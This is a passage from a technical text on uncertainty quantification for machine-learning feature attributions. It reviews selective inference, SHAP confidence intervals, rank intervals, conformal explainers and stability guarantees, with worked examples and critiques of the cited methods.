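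If there is no real difference, z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2σ²/|M| before step 3 restricts it, where σ² is the noise variance of a pixel and |M| is the number of pixels in the region. Step 3 is feasible because many common network layers are piecewise linear. As z changes, each value in the map follows a series of straight lines, so the method can compute the exact values of z at which it crosses the threshold for highlighting.

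When there is no real difference, the p-value falls below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time. Miwa and colleagues checked this on 1,000 pairs of pure-noise images at each of four sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels. The selective test kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%, while the ordinary test did not. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of possible regions, also controlled false positives but found the fewest real differences. An image of 256 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible regions, which makes the corrected threshold so small that almost no difference can meet it.

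In one brain scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 to two decimal places and the selective one was 0.78. In a scan with a tumour, the selective p-value was 0.0002.

The guarantee depends on independent normal noise with a known variance in every pixel, and on a piecewise linear network and saliency map. The comparison with a healthy person is also a problem because two healthy brains differ in shape and brightness. The hypothesis of no difference is therefore false even without a tumour, and the test would reject it if the scan were precise enough. *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023) instead compares the region with the rest of the same image, but healthy tissue is not uniformly bright either. Both tests compare brightness, so a small p-value does not show that the region influenced the network's prediction.

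## Average importance and the ranking of features

Lenders and researchers often want to know which features matter most across many cases. A common measure is the mean absolute SHAP value. For income, this is the average of the absolute values of every applicant's income attribution. If income has the highest average, a report on the model might call it "the most important feature".

That claim compares income with every other feature, so a 95% interval for each feature is not enough. If a model has 20 features and their intervals miss independently, the chance that all 20 contain their targets is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This chance is called simultaneous coverage. The Bonferroni correction raises it to at least 95% by giving each interval 99.75% coverage, which makes the intervals about 54% wider.

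If income's widened interval lies entirely above all the others, the claim is well supported. If the intervals overlap, they don't settle the question. Suppose income and savings have averages of 10 and 9, each with a standard error of 0.5, so their ordinary 95% intervals overlap. If the two features' absolute attributions have a correlation of 0.9 across applicants, the difference of 1 has a standard error of only 0.22, which is strong evidence that income matters more. If the correlation is −0.5, the standard error is 0.87 and the difference could easily be noise.

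### Importance in the population

An auditor of a fixed model can treat the mean absolute SHAP value as an average over cases and compute its standard error in the usual way, but a scientist needs an interval for a feature's importance in the population, regardless of which model is fitted.

Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, define such a measure. Their payoff for a set of features is the best predictive performance that any function of those features could achieve, measured, for example, by the share of variance explained. Suppose income alone could explain 30% of the variance in losses, savings alone 20%, and both together 40%. Income adds 30 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its importance is the average, 25 points. Savings gets 15, and the two add up to 40. Two identical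 features share the credit equally, whereas a measure based on removing one feature at a time would give both zero.

With 20 features, the exact calculation needs more than a million models, one for each subset of features. Williamson and Feng instead sample a number of subsets proportional to the number of cases, fit a model for each distinct subset, and measure its performance on held-out data. They then estimate the importances from these results with a weighted regression like Kernel SHAP's. The variance of the estimate is approximately the sum of the variance due to limited data and the variance due to sampling a limited number of subsets.

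Small differences between the fitted models and the best possible ones do little harm, because performance peaks at the best function and, near that peak, falls only with the square of the error. An error of 0.1 lowers performance by about 0.01. If the models' errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases, their effect is therefore negligible compared with ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as n^(−1/2).

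Williamson and Feng report good performance in simulations. When they predicted deaths in intensive care, different learning algorithms gave similar importances.

### Mean absolute and mean squared SHAP

Most SHAP software reports the size of a feature's attributions, which differs from its contribution to predictive performance. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct intervals for the population versions of mean absolute and mean squared SHAP. These are the population averages of |φ(X)| and φ(X)², where φ(x) is a feature's SHAP value, using marginal replacement, for the true regression function μ(x), the average outcome among cases with features x.

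Averaging a fitted model's squared SHAP values is the obvious way to estimate average importance, but errors in the model have a first-order effect on the result. If the true SHAP value for a case is 2 and the estimate is 1.8, the square is 3.24 instead of 4. When a model shrinks its predictions, the squares are too small for many cases, so averaging doesn't remove the error.

More data can make the coverage worse. Suppose the bias shrinks as n^(−1/3), a plausible rate for a flexible model. Going from 1,000 cases to a million makes the bias 10 times smaller but the interval about 32 times narrower, so the interval becomes more likely to miss the true value.

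Whitehouse and colleagues remove the first-order error with two correction terms. For the mean squared SHAP value, they average

φ̂(X)² + 2φ̂(X) · [ψ(X, X′) − φ̂(X)] + w(X′) · [Y′ − μ̂(X′)]

over pairs of cases. X is the case to explain, and X′ is another case, with outcome Y′, that supplies the replacement values. φ̂ is an estimate of the SHAP values, μ̂ is the fitted model, and ψ(X, X′) is the SHAP value that μ̂ gives when X′ is the only background case.

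The term with ψ corrects errors in φ̂. In the example, if ψ averages to the true value of 2, this term adds 2 × 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.72, and the total becomes 3.96. The remaining error of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 error in φ̂.

However, ψ comes from the fitted model, which may be wrong, so the last term compares the model's predictions with real outcomes. The weight w(X′) measures how much an error at X′ affects the result. SHAP queries the model on mixtures of two people's features, so errors matter more for combinations that are common among mixtures but rare among real people.

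The 95% interval is the corrected average plus or minus 1.96 · σ̂/√n, where σ̂ is an estimated standard deviation. The theory requires the analyst to fit φ̂, μ̂ and w on separate data. It also assumes that the ratio of a combination's probability among mixtures to its probability among real cases doesn't vary too much.

This assumption excludes many realistic datasets, although Whitehouse and colleagues call it mild. It requires the ratio to have a finite moment of order slightly above 2. For two features with a joint normal distribution, a direct calculation shows that the assumption holds only if their correlation is between −0.5 and 0.5. The theorem would therefore not cover the earlier example in which income and savings had a correlation of 0.99.

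The mean absolute SHAP value is harder to estimate because |φ| has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. The correction for φ̂ multiplies the error by this slope. If a feature is irrelevant to some applicants, their true SHAP values are zero, so the sign of even a tiny error in φ̂ determines which slope the correction uses, however much data there is.

Whitehouse and colleagues replace |φ| with |φ| · tanh(β|φ|), which is smooth at zero and close to |φ| elsewhere. With β = 10, a SHAP value of 1 is practically unchanged, but 0.05 becomes 0.023. With β = 100, 0.05 is practically unchanged too. A larger β reduces this distortion but bends the curve more sharply at zero, which makes the estimate more sensitive to errors in φ̂.

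The solution is to let β grow with the amount of data, n. If non-zero SHAP values don't pile up near zero, β must grow faster than n^(1/4) but slower than n^(1/2). These are only rates of growth, so they don't determine which β an analyst should use on a particular dataset.

If a feature is irrelevant for every individual, its SHAP values are all zero. The error of the estimate then shrinks faster than 1/√n, but so does the estimated standard error. Their ratio may not follow a normal distribution, so the factor of 1.96 isn't justified.

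The remedy is to clip the variance from below, replacing the estimate with a small constant c whenever it is less than c. The interval then shrinks more slowly than the error, and coverage for an irrelevant feature approaches 100%. (The printed formula has the symbol for a minimum, which would cap the variance instead. The text makes clear that a maximum is meant.)

The paper doesn't report how often its intervals contain their targets, so their coverage at realistic sample sizes is still unknown. The experiments in its appendix measure only the error of the estimated SHAP values, on simulated data with five features. With 20,000 cases, the mean squared error was 0.141 for a corrected method and 0.288 for an uncorrected one. The uncorrected method also split its data in half, while the corrected one used all the data twice, so the correction may not explain the whole difference.

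### Intervals for ranks

Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, put intervals around the ranks themselves. The target is the rank that a feature of a fixed model would have with unlimited cases. Their procedure for 90% simultaneous coverage works as follows:

1. Compute the absolute SHAP value of every feature for each of n cases.
2. For each pair of features, take the difference in every case and use a paired t-test in each direction to check whether one average is higher.
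3. Adjust the p-values for the number of tests. Holm's method multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and never lets an adjusted p-value fall below the one before it.
4. Keep the comparisons with an adjusted p-value of 0.1 or less.
5. Set a feature's best possible rank to one plus the number of features that are significantly more important. Its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number that are significantly less important.

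A rank interval can miss the true rank only if at least one of the kept comparisons is wrong, and the adjustment limits the chance of that to 10%. The last step comes from *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018).

Neuhof and Benjamini applied the procedure to a model of bicycle rentals, using 50 cases:

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | 90% interval for rank |
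|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 1 |
| Year | 44.8 | 2 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | 3–4 |
| Working day | 29.0 | 3–5 |
| Month | 24.0 | 4–5 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 6 |
| Day | 5.7 | 7 |

A sample of 50 cases is enough to show that hour is the most important feature, but not to show whether working day outranks month. Across 1,000 samples of that size, the two most common rankings appeared 69.4% and 29.1% of the time, and they differed in the order of working day and month.

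The same intervals give a set that contains the true top k features with at least 90% probability. It consists of every feature whose interval reaches rank k or better. For the top three, the set is the hour, the year, temperature and working day.

In most simulations, the rank intervals had simultaneous coverage of almost 100%, well above the intended 90%, so they were wider than necessary. A simpler method, which resamples the cases and takes the middle 90% of each feature's ranks, sometimes fell short of the intended coverage.

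But coverage collapsed in a simulation where some features had very large attributions in rare cases. The model was a random forest with 30 features. Besides Holm's method, Neuhof and Benjamini tried Min-P, an adjustment based on the bootstrap:

| Cases | Simultaneous coverage, Holm | Simultaneous coverage, Min-P |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 63% |
| 500 | 1% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 1% | 14% |

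More data made the results worse, probably because most samples still contained too few of the rare cases. For example, if feature A has an absolute attribution of 1 in almost every case but 20,000 in one case out of 10,000, and feature B's is always close to 2, then A should rank first because its true average is about 3. But 74% of samples of 3,000 cases contain no extreme case, and in those samples the test ranks B first with high confidence.

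Neuhof and Benjamini recommend a robust test for such data. Robust tests typically compare something other than the average, such as the median. In this example, comparing medians would correctly put B first, but a user who wanted the ranking by average would still get the wrong answer.

The procedure can also rank features across retrained models, using one set of importances from each model. Neuhof and Benjamini did this for COMPAS, with training sets of 3,000 cases drawn from a dataset of about 6,000. As with naive resampling, training more models narrows the intervals for the ranks without adding data, so the intervals may not contain the features' ranks in the population.

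### Verifying the top features

Goldwasser and Hooker ask a narrower question: how many of the top places in a ranking are secure? Their method needs no explicit correction for multiple tests. To verify the order of the top features with an error limit of 5%:

1. Estimate every feature's importance and standard error, and sort the features.
2. Test whether the feature in first place really is more important than each feature below it, and take the largest p-value.
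3. If that p-value is at most 0.05, count first place as verified and test second place against the features below it in the same way.
4. Continue until a place fails.

The chance that any verified place is wrong is at most 5%. When the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, as it is if all the standard errors are equal, the p-value for first place is

2 · [1 − Φ(z)], with z = (φ̂₁ − φ̂₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

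where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, φ̂₁ and φ̂₂ are the two highest estimates, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard errors. The factor of 2 is needed because the data choose the winner: if two features are equally important, either could come first by chance. The number of features doesn't enter the formula. The winner has to beat every rival, so adding rivals doesn't make a false claim easier.

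Suppose income, savings and loan length have estimated importances of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.35, each with a standard error of 0.03. Comparing income with savings gives a z of 2.36 and a p-value of 0.018, so income's first place is verified. Comparing savings with loan length gives a z of 1.18 and a p-value of 0.24, so their order remains uncertain.

A related test checks whether the top K features are the right set, whatever their order. It compares each feature inside the set with each one outside. Goldwasser and Hooker tried both tests on SHAP values for single predictions, where the only uncertainty was sampling error. They explained 30 cases from each of five datasets 50 times and recorded the error rate for the worst case:

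| Error limit | Highest error rate, order | Highest error rate, top-five set |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 20% | 12% | 12% |

The tests' error rates stayed within their limits, but the tests often verified few places in the ranking. On German Credit, with the 5% limit, they couldn't verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the applicants, and the median number of verified places was one.

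The tests assume that the features' estimates are independent. Kernel SHAP's estimates violate this assumption slightly, with no visible harm in the experiments, but average importances computed from the same cases could violate it badly. If two equally important features have estimates with a correlation of −0.5, a test that assumes independence would wrongly declare them different about 11% of the time instead of 5%. Neuhof and Benjamini's paired tests avoid this problem.

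Making more queries and repeating an ordinary test until a place in the ranking is verified raises the error rate, so Goldwasser and Hooker offer two alternatives. One, SPRT-SHAP, keeps all its data but requires stronger evidence, using a test designed to be repeated as data accumulate. In nine of ten combinations of dataset and error limit, it couldn't reliably verify the order of the top five features within 50,000 samples.

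StableSHAP discards the estimates for the two features it failed to separate and draws new samples for both. The number it needs for each is about

(1.96 / gap)² · (s₁² + s₂²)

for a 5% limit, where the gap is the difference between the two estimates and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of single samples. With a gap of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.5, this is 769 samples per feature. Halving the gap quadruples the number.

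Fresh samples make each new test independent of the last, but the chance of an error still grows with each test. If two features are exactly equal, two independent tests with a 10% limit will wrongly separate them 19% of the time. StableSHAP's measured error rates never exceeded the limits, though some reached them. However, the experiment included only cases in which the algorithm verified the top features in at least 90% of runs, which leaves out most near-ties, where repeated testing causes the most errors.

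### RoSHAP

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, rank features by a single score that rewards stability. They resample the training data, refit the model, and add up each feature's absolute SHAP values over the cases left out of that resample. After many repetitions, the score is

(1 − P₀) · m² / s

where P₀ is the share of refits in which the feature's total is zero, m is the median of the non-zero totals, and s is the standard deviation of the totals. A feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 that every refit uses scores 50. If the standard deviation doubles, the score falls to 25.

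RoSHAP was tested on simulated data with 600 cases and 1,000 features, of which only ten were related to the outcome. With 1,000 refits, it placed eight of the ten in its top 12 and ranked the other two 53rd and 85th. With ten refits, it placed the same eight in the top 12 using about a hundredth of the computation. An ordinary SHAP ranking from one model placed five of the ten in its top 12 according to the paper's table (four according to its text), and assigned zero importance to the feature with the strongest true effect.

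RoSHAP is a stability score with no guarantee about the ranking. It has no stated error rate and no cutoff to separate real features from noise. In the simulation, a pure noise feature ranked seventh, above four real features.

Xiang and colleagues prove that a feature's total is approximately normal, which would allow an interval for the total. But the proof assumes that the attributions of different cases are independent. All the cases in one run share the same refitted model, so if that model doesn't use a feature, every attribution for the feature is zero. This happened in 37% of refits for one of the ten real features, so its total was exactly zero too often for a normal distribution to describe it.

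## Conformal and stability guarantees

Conformal prediction needs past cases with known answers, but a lender's records don't include how much an applicant's savings truly contributed to their score. Marx and colleagues therefore simulate cases with known explanations. Other researchers use real cases and replace the true attribution with something they can compute or observe.

### Predicting the output of a slower explainer

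One replacement is the output of a slow but accurate explainer. Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression*, train a fast model to imitate such an explainer and put conformal intervals around its predictions:

1. Run the slow explainer on past cases, and train a regression model to predict its attributions from each case's features and the original model's output.
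2. Run both on a separate calibration set, and record the absolute difference for every feature and case.
3. Use each feature's differences to set the width of its intervals, as in split conformal prediction.

A feature's 95% intervals contain the slow explainer's attribution at least 95% of the time, on average over applicants and calibration sets. The intervals don't account for error in the slow explainer. If it uses sampling, the guarantee applies to the result of its next run, not to the value it would converge to with more samples.

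The tests used ensembles of decision trees on 30 public datasets. The reference explainer was TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for such models. When other tree ensembles imitated TreeSHAP, the average 95% interval was between 1% and 19% as wide as the range of the feature's attributions, with a median of about 7%. When a neural network imitated it, the average interval was wider than the range on 14 of the 30 datasets. Features with tiny attributions probably caused most of this. On a dataset about customers who cancel a service, the interval averaged 25 times the range when all 32 features were included, but 0.2 times the range for the ten most important.

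Alkhatib and colleagues infer the 95% coverage from the theorem and report only interval widths. They also used the calibration set to tune the model they were explaining, which slightly breaks exchangeability, so counting the actual misses would have been a useful check. The method could save little time in these tests because TreeSHAP never needed more than six seconds for a whole test set. It should be more useful for slow explainers such as Kernel SHAP, although the explainer must still run on every training and calibration case.

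The guarantee also holds for only one feature at a time. On a census-income dataset with 105 features after encoding, if the intervals missed independently, the chance that all of them covered the true values would be below 1%. *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction* (Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson, 2024) therefore uses a single interval for the whole explanation. The method starts from a fast approximation such as FastSHAP, a neural network that outputs Shapley values in one pass, and predicts how similar its explanation is to the true Shapley values. Conformal calibration turns that prediction into an interval. A user can then reject any explanation whose similarity might be too low, but can't tell from the score which feature is wrong. The paper tests the method on 20 public datasets.

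Napolitano, Vaiani and Cagliero (2023), in *Learning Confidence Intervals for Feature Importance*, also train a fast explainer, but without conformal calibration or any other coverage guarantee. Their method, Interval FastSHAP, explains a random forest whose trees disagree:

1. For each case, use the spread of the trees' predictions to set a lower and an upper bound on the predicted probability.
2. Train a neural network to predict both bounds from any subset of the features.
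3. Train one FastSHAP explainer for each bound, and report the two attributions as the ends of an interval.

On four small datasets, Interval FastSHAP's intervals were between 1.04 and 2.2 times as wide as those from a version of Kernel SHAP that converges to the exact answer for each bound. Ordinary Kernel SHAP's intervals were 1.8 to 6 times as wide as the same reference, and a simple Monte Carlo method came closest to the reference widths on three of the four datasets.

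Even the reference intervals can be too narrow, because an attribution depends on how much a prediction changes, not on its level. In a model with one feature, for example, the trees' predictions might run from 0.2 to 0.4 without the feature and from 0.5 to 0.7 with it. Both bounds rise by 0.3, so the interval is a single point at 0.3. But one tree's prediction could have risen from 0.4 to 0.5 and another's from 0.2 to 0.7, which gives attributions of 0.1 and 0.5.

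### Keeping enough of the image to preserve the prediction

It is easy to check whether a model still predicts the same class after someone hides part of an image. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, use this check in place of a true attribution. Their conformal explainers turn a saliency map into a region that should be enough to preserve the prediction:

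1. For each calibration image, compute the saliency map.
2. Find the highest threshold at which the pixels above it, with all the others set to a neutral value, still produce the original class.
3. Choose a cutoff that is at or below this threshold for about 95% of the calibration images.
4. For a new image, keep every pixel whose attribution reaches the cutoff.

Alkhatib and Lowry prove that, with a probability of at least 95%, the region contains a smaller set of top-ranked pixels that preserves the prediction on its own. They describe the result more broadly, as a limit of 5% on the chance of leaving out a feature that the prediction needs. The region usually contains other pixels too, and these can change the prediction. For example, the top 10% of pixels might show a dog, while the top 30% also include a tennis ball, which the network then predicts instead.

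They tested five explainers on six image datasets. Besides thresholding single pixels, they tried three other rules, two of which keep or drop whole patches of similar pixels. These are the results for one of the patch rules with FastSHAP on photographs of ten kinds of animal:

| Stated level | Predictions preserved | Average share of the image kept |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.4% | 49% |
| 95% | 93.0% | 24% |
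| 90% | 88.2% | 18% |
| 85% | 84.4% | 14% |

At the 95% level, the regions preserved fewer than 95% of predictions in 71 of 100 combinations of explainer, rule and dataset. This count excludes a playing-card dataset whose figures in the paper seem to be misprinted. Many of the shortfalls were small, but single-pixel regions from one gradient-based explainer preserved only 78.7% of predictions on photographs of dogs and cats. That gap is too large to be due to chance, given 3,188 calibration images and 9,312 test images. The most likely cause is extra pixels that change the prediction.

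Kernel SHAP reached the stated level on the animal photographs with the patch rule in the table, preserving 95.7% of predictions, but its regions were useless. They covered 94.5% of the image on average, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points. That is the largest standard deviation possible for this average, and it occurs only if each region is either the whole image or empty. The method must therefore have returned the full photograph about 95% of the time and almost nothing otherwise.

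### Soft stability

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of extra pixels changing a prediction. LIME selected patches of a photograph that were enough for a network to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle. Adding three more patches from the same photograph changed the prediction to "coral reef".

They measure how common such changes are for a given explanation. Let α be the selected features, and let α′ be α plus up to r others, drawn at random so that every possible addition is equally likely. The soft stability of the explanation is

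τᵣ = P[the model predicts the same class from α′ as from α]

Estimating it requires no calibration set. The explainer draws N random additions, queries the model on each, and counts how many leave the prediction unchanged. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, this share is within ε of the true stability if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 738 queries, whatever the number of features or the size of r.

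A yes-or-no version needs fewer queries. If 59 random additions all preserve the prediction, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of all additions would change it. Jin and colleagues call this a certificate of hard stability, although hard stability strictly means that no addition of up to r features changes the prediction. They divide each image into 196 patches and select the top 49. There are 529,544 ways to add up to three of the remaining 147, so about 26,000 additions could still change the prediction of a certified explanation. If one omitted patch always changed the prediction, it would appear in only 2% of the additions, so the explanation could still have a stability of 98%.

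An earlier method, MuS, gives a guarantee for every addition, but the guarantee applies to a model that averages the original model's predictions over many copies of the input. Each copy keeps any given feature with probability λ. An added feature affects only the copies that keep it, so it moves each class's averaged score by at most λ and can reduce the leading class's lead over its rival by at most 2λ. That lead is at most 1, so the guarantee can't extend beyond 1/(2λ) added features. With λ = 0.25, the limit is two features. A smaller λ raises the limit but makes the averaged model less accurate.

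Jin and colleagues compared the two approaches on 2,000 photographs and 10,653 tweets. Sampling gave informative results for far larger additions than MuS could handle, and it worked on the original model. Sampling has this advantage partly because it certifies a weaker property, covering only most additions while MuS covers all of them.

The two can also be combined. Jin and colleagues prove that averaging multiplies the gap between 100% and a lower bound on stability by λ, so with λ = 0.5 a bound of 80% becomes 90%. In their experiments, light averaging usually raised the measured stability too, with little loss of accuracy. For image models, LIME and SHAP explanations were more stable than gradient-based ones, and all of them were more stable than a random selection of patches. The methods differed less on text.

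A stable explanation can still be wrong. If a model predicts "horse" for every image, any selection of patches is perfectly stable. More realistically, suppose a network predicts "horse" whenever it detects either a horse or a watermark. A selection that shows only the horse is perfectly stable, but an auditor who relied on it would not learn about the watermark.

Stability is also defined relative to the prediction from the selected patches, not the prediction from the full image. If the selected patches produce "coral reef" and adding others doesn't change that, the explanation is stable even if the network predicted "turtle" for the full image. A user should check that the selected patches give the same prediction as the full image before looking at stability.

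### Calibrating the prediction first

Calibrated Explanations, a software package for tabular data, derives the uncertainty of feature weights from the uncertainty of the prediction. For classifiers, it uses a Venn-Abers predictor, a method related to conformal prediction. To explain Alice's risk of default, the predictor recalibrates the model's score twice, once with her added to the calibration cases as a borrower who defaulted and once as a borrower who repaid. The two resulting probabilities form an interval, which narrows as the calibration set grows.

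To get a feature's weight, the package changes the feature's value, computes a new interval, and compares it with the original prediction. Suppose Alice's calibrated risk is 0.40 and changing her savings gives an interval from 0.28 to 0.34. Her actual savings then add between 0.06 and 0.12 to her risk.

Venn-Abers guarantees that one of its two probabilities, the one computed with the borrower's true outcome, is calibrated, so 40% of all borrowers for whom it is 0.40 default. This guarantee doesn't extend to the weights. The version of Alice with different savings is not a real applicant, so she will never have an outcome to compare with the prediction, and she may be unlike anyone in the calibration set. The range around a weight therefore shows how uncertainty in the predictions affects the weight, but it has no coverage rate that can be checked.

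These intervals are at least becoming faster to compute. Yapicioglu reports in *Uncertainty Considerations of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems* that a fast version of the method is up to 19 times faster for regression, and 200 times faster than SHAP applied to a calibrated model.

### Calibrating on observed outcomes

Some attributions depend on the outcome, so they can be observed for past cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (Chandy, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measures the importance of modalities, which are whole sources of data such as a brain scan or a protein measurement. The payoff for a set of modalities is how much it reduces the loss on one case, compared with using none. Suppose a patient's cognitive score is 10, and a model predicts 6 without any modalities and 9 with the brain scan. The squared error falls from 16 to 1, so the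 payoff for the scan is 15.

The intervals take four steps:

1. On half of the data, train a separate model for every subset of the modalities.
2. On the other half, compute each case's Shapley values from the recorded outcomes.
3. Fit two curves that predict a low and a high quantile of these values from the case's features.
4. For a new case, report the range between the curves.

The interval is meant to contain the Shapley value that the modality will have once the patient's outcome is known. This differs from a SHAP value for the prediction, which can be computed without the outcome. Even unlimited data would not shrink the interval to a point, because a patient's outcome is partly unpredictable.

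Chandy and colleagues guarantee coverage for weighted averages over patients, although their description of it as conditional on the observed features suggests a guarantee for each patient. For instance, a weight of 1 for women and 0 for men gives a guarantee about coverage among women. The bound is the stated coverage minus a slack term, which comes from the penalties that keep the two curves smooth. They don't report the size of the slack, the measured coverage or the widths of the intervals.

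Their experiments tested whether the intervals help choose modalities. For each case, they selected the modalities with the highest upper quantiles, so an uncertain modality could be chosen over one that is reliably useful. They used simulated data with ten modalities, handwritten digits cut into nine patches, and records of 557 people from an Alzheimer's study with three modalities (amyloid-β, tau and MRI). On the simulated data, the models came close to their best accuracy with far fewer than ten modalities. On the Alzheimer's data, accuracy improved quickly up to two modalities and then levelled off or fell slightly.

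Another test assesses whether a modality matters within a subgroup. MRI had a p-value of 0.0002 for women and 1.00 for men. The test treats a fitted curve as exact, but the curve comes from only about 175 calibration cases, so the p-values probably exaggerate the evidence.

### What "guaranteed" means for one person

Conformal coverage is an average over all applicants, so most of the misses could fall on a small group, such as self-employed applicants for whom the fast explainer approximates the slow one poorly. If a lender advertised its conformal intervals as "guaranteed explanations", an applicant might wrongly take this to mean that her own explanation is very probably right.

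The lender could calibrate separately for each group, which *Conformal Prediction via Regression-as-Classification* (2024) calls Mondrian conformal prediction. For 95% intervals, each group needs at least 19 calibration cases, and with exactly 19, the width is the largest of their errors. Self-employed applicants would probably get wider intervals, which would at least show that their explanations are less certain. But the guarantee would still hold only on average within each group.

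Intervals can also adapt to individuals. Alkhatib and colleagues divide each calibration error by an estimate of how difficult the case is, then multiply by the new case's difficulty to build its interval. An applicant unlike any previous one then gets a wider interval. This redistributes width among applicants but doesn't create a guarantee for each one. Estimating difficulty can also remove the speed advantage of a fast explainer. On a dataset of vehicle sensor readings, estimating it from the nearest neighbours took the total time to 262 seconds, compared with six for TreeSHAP.

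Soft stability does come with a guarantee for each case, because the only randomness is in the additions the explainer draws. At 95% confidence, on average at most 50 of 1,000 stability estimates would be off by more than the stated margin, whichever applicants they concern. A lender can be that certain about Alice's explanation only because it can measure stability directly by querying the model.

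The same is true of a slow explainer's attributions. If Alice disputes an interval from the fast explainer, the lender can run the slow one on her case and give her the result.

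## Errors that a narrow interval can hide

A slow explainer can replace a fast one, and more queries can reduce the remaining sampling error. Neither step helps if the explainer would give a misleading answer even with unlimited queries. Averaging reduces random error, which varies between runs, but not systematic error, which is the same on every run.

More queries can make the interval less likely to contain the correct attribution. Suppose an explainer overstates an attribution by 0.05 on average, and its standard error is 0.5/√N after N queries. With 100 queries, the 95% interval contains the correct value about 83% of the time. With 10,000 queries, it almost never does, although it still contains the value the explainer converges to 95% of the time.

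Rerunning an explainer measures only the random part of its error. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) computed each attribution from 200 random feature orders. The researchers ran every method twice, used the average difference between the runs to estimate sampling error, and excluded that error from the method's distance to a benchmark. Someone auditing a real model has no benchmark but can compare explainers, as *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) does for language models. The paper argues that if the model were the only source of bias, every method would show the same bias. The methods differed on the same model and random seed, so at least some of them add their own bias.

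### A model that responds to exactly one of two features

Suppose a bank's fraud model outputs 1 when either a customer's card or her phone is abroad, but not both, and 0 otherwise. The bank explains the output for a customer travelling abroad with both, using a customer with both at home as the baseline.

| Order of revealing | Contribution of card | Contribution of phone |
|---|---|---|
| Card, then phone | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
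| Phone, then card | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | 0 |

Both attributions are zero, although the output depends only on where the two items are and bringing either one home would set off the alarm. If an explainer samples N random orders, each item's contribution is 1 in about half of them and −1 in the rest, so the standard error is 1/√N. The 95% interval is 0 ± 0.20 after 100 orders and 0 ± 0.02 after 10,000. This interval has the right coverage for the Shapley value, but a user could easily read it as strong evidence that the phone's location doesn't matter.

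A linear surrogate, the kind of model LIME fits, can give the same result. If it has an intercept and weights the four combinations equally, the average output is 0.5 whether the card is abroad or at home, and likewise for the phone, so both coefficients are zero and the surrogate predicts 0.5 everywhere. Its interval has the same width as the one above.

Other reasonable settings give different answers:

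| Explainer | Attribution of each feature |
|---|---|
| Shapley value, baseline with both at home | 0 |
| Shapley value, background with all four combinations equally common | −0.25 |
| Linear surrogate, equal weights, intercept | 0 |
| Linear surrogate, equal weights, no intercept | 0.33 |
| Linear surrogate, intercept, weight halved for each item changed | −0.33 |

With enough queries, each explainer would produce a narrow interval around its own answer, and several of these intervals would not overlap.

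The natural remedy is to add an interaction term for the pair. The model's output is exactly card + phone − 2 · card · phone, so the attributions become 1 for each feature and −2 for their interaction. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes a general version, n-Shapley values, which add interactions among up to n features.

Scoring pairs of features is not always enough, because some effects depend on three features at once. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, study a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of three features are present and 0 otherwise. If each feature is independently present half the time, the expected output is ½ whenever any feature is unknown, so no pair has an effect without the third. Some interaction scores are therefore zero for every pair, while others spread the three-way effect over the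 pairs as scores of ¼ or −¼.

Aghilar and colleagues instead measure how much a feature reduces the prediction error in its least and most favourable contexts. In their example, the reduction is zero until the other two features are known and ½ afterwards. The same calculation for the fraud model, with all four combinations equally common, gives zero for the phone alone and ½ once the card's location is known. This reveals the dependence that the zero attributions hid, but calculating it exactly requires checking every subset of the features.

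### Reading BayesLIME's error term

BayesLIME exposes the surrogate's poor fit in the fraud example because it estimates the mismatch between the surrogate and the model separately from the coefficients. The surrogate predicts 0.5 when the output is 0 or 1, so every error is 0.5 in size, however many queries the explainer makes. With more queries, the coefficients' intervals shrink toward zero width, but s, the scale of the error term, stays at 0.5.

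A user would have to look beyond the attributions and their intervals to notice the problem. The quality score of Slack and colleagues would be about 0.8 here, compared with about 4 if s were 0.1, but there is no standard threshold for a bad score. It is easier to interpret a comparison of s with the standard deviation of the model's outputs over the same perturbations. Both are 0.5 in this example, so the surrogate explains none of the variation. This comparison shows the user that the linear description fails, but not that the two features interact.

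The intervals give some warning when queries are few, because their width is proportional to s. Slack and colleagues tested this on a function of two variables with a different linear rule in each quadrant. The slopes were 0.3 and 0.2 where both variables were positive, for example, and −1 and −0.05 where both were negative. Narrower intervals tended to go with attributions closer to the true slopes. A user can compare cases this way only if each gets the same number of queries. If the explainer keeps querying until every interval is equally narrow, interval width no longer gives this warning.

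Someone can also build a model that yields misleading perturbation-based explanations, and Slack and colleagues expect their Bayesian versions to inherit this weakness.

### Adding uncertainty near a complicated decision boundary

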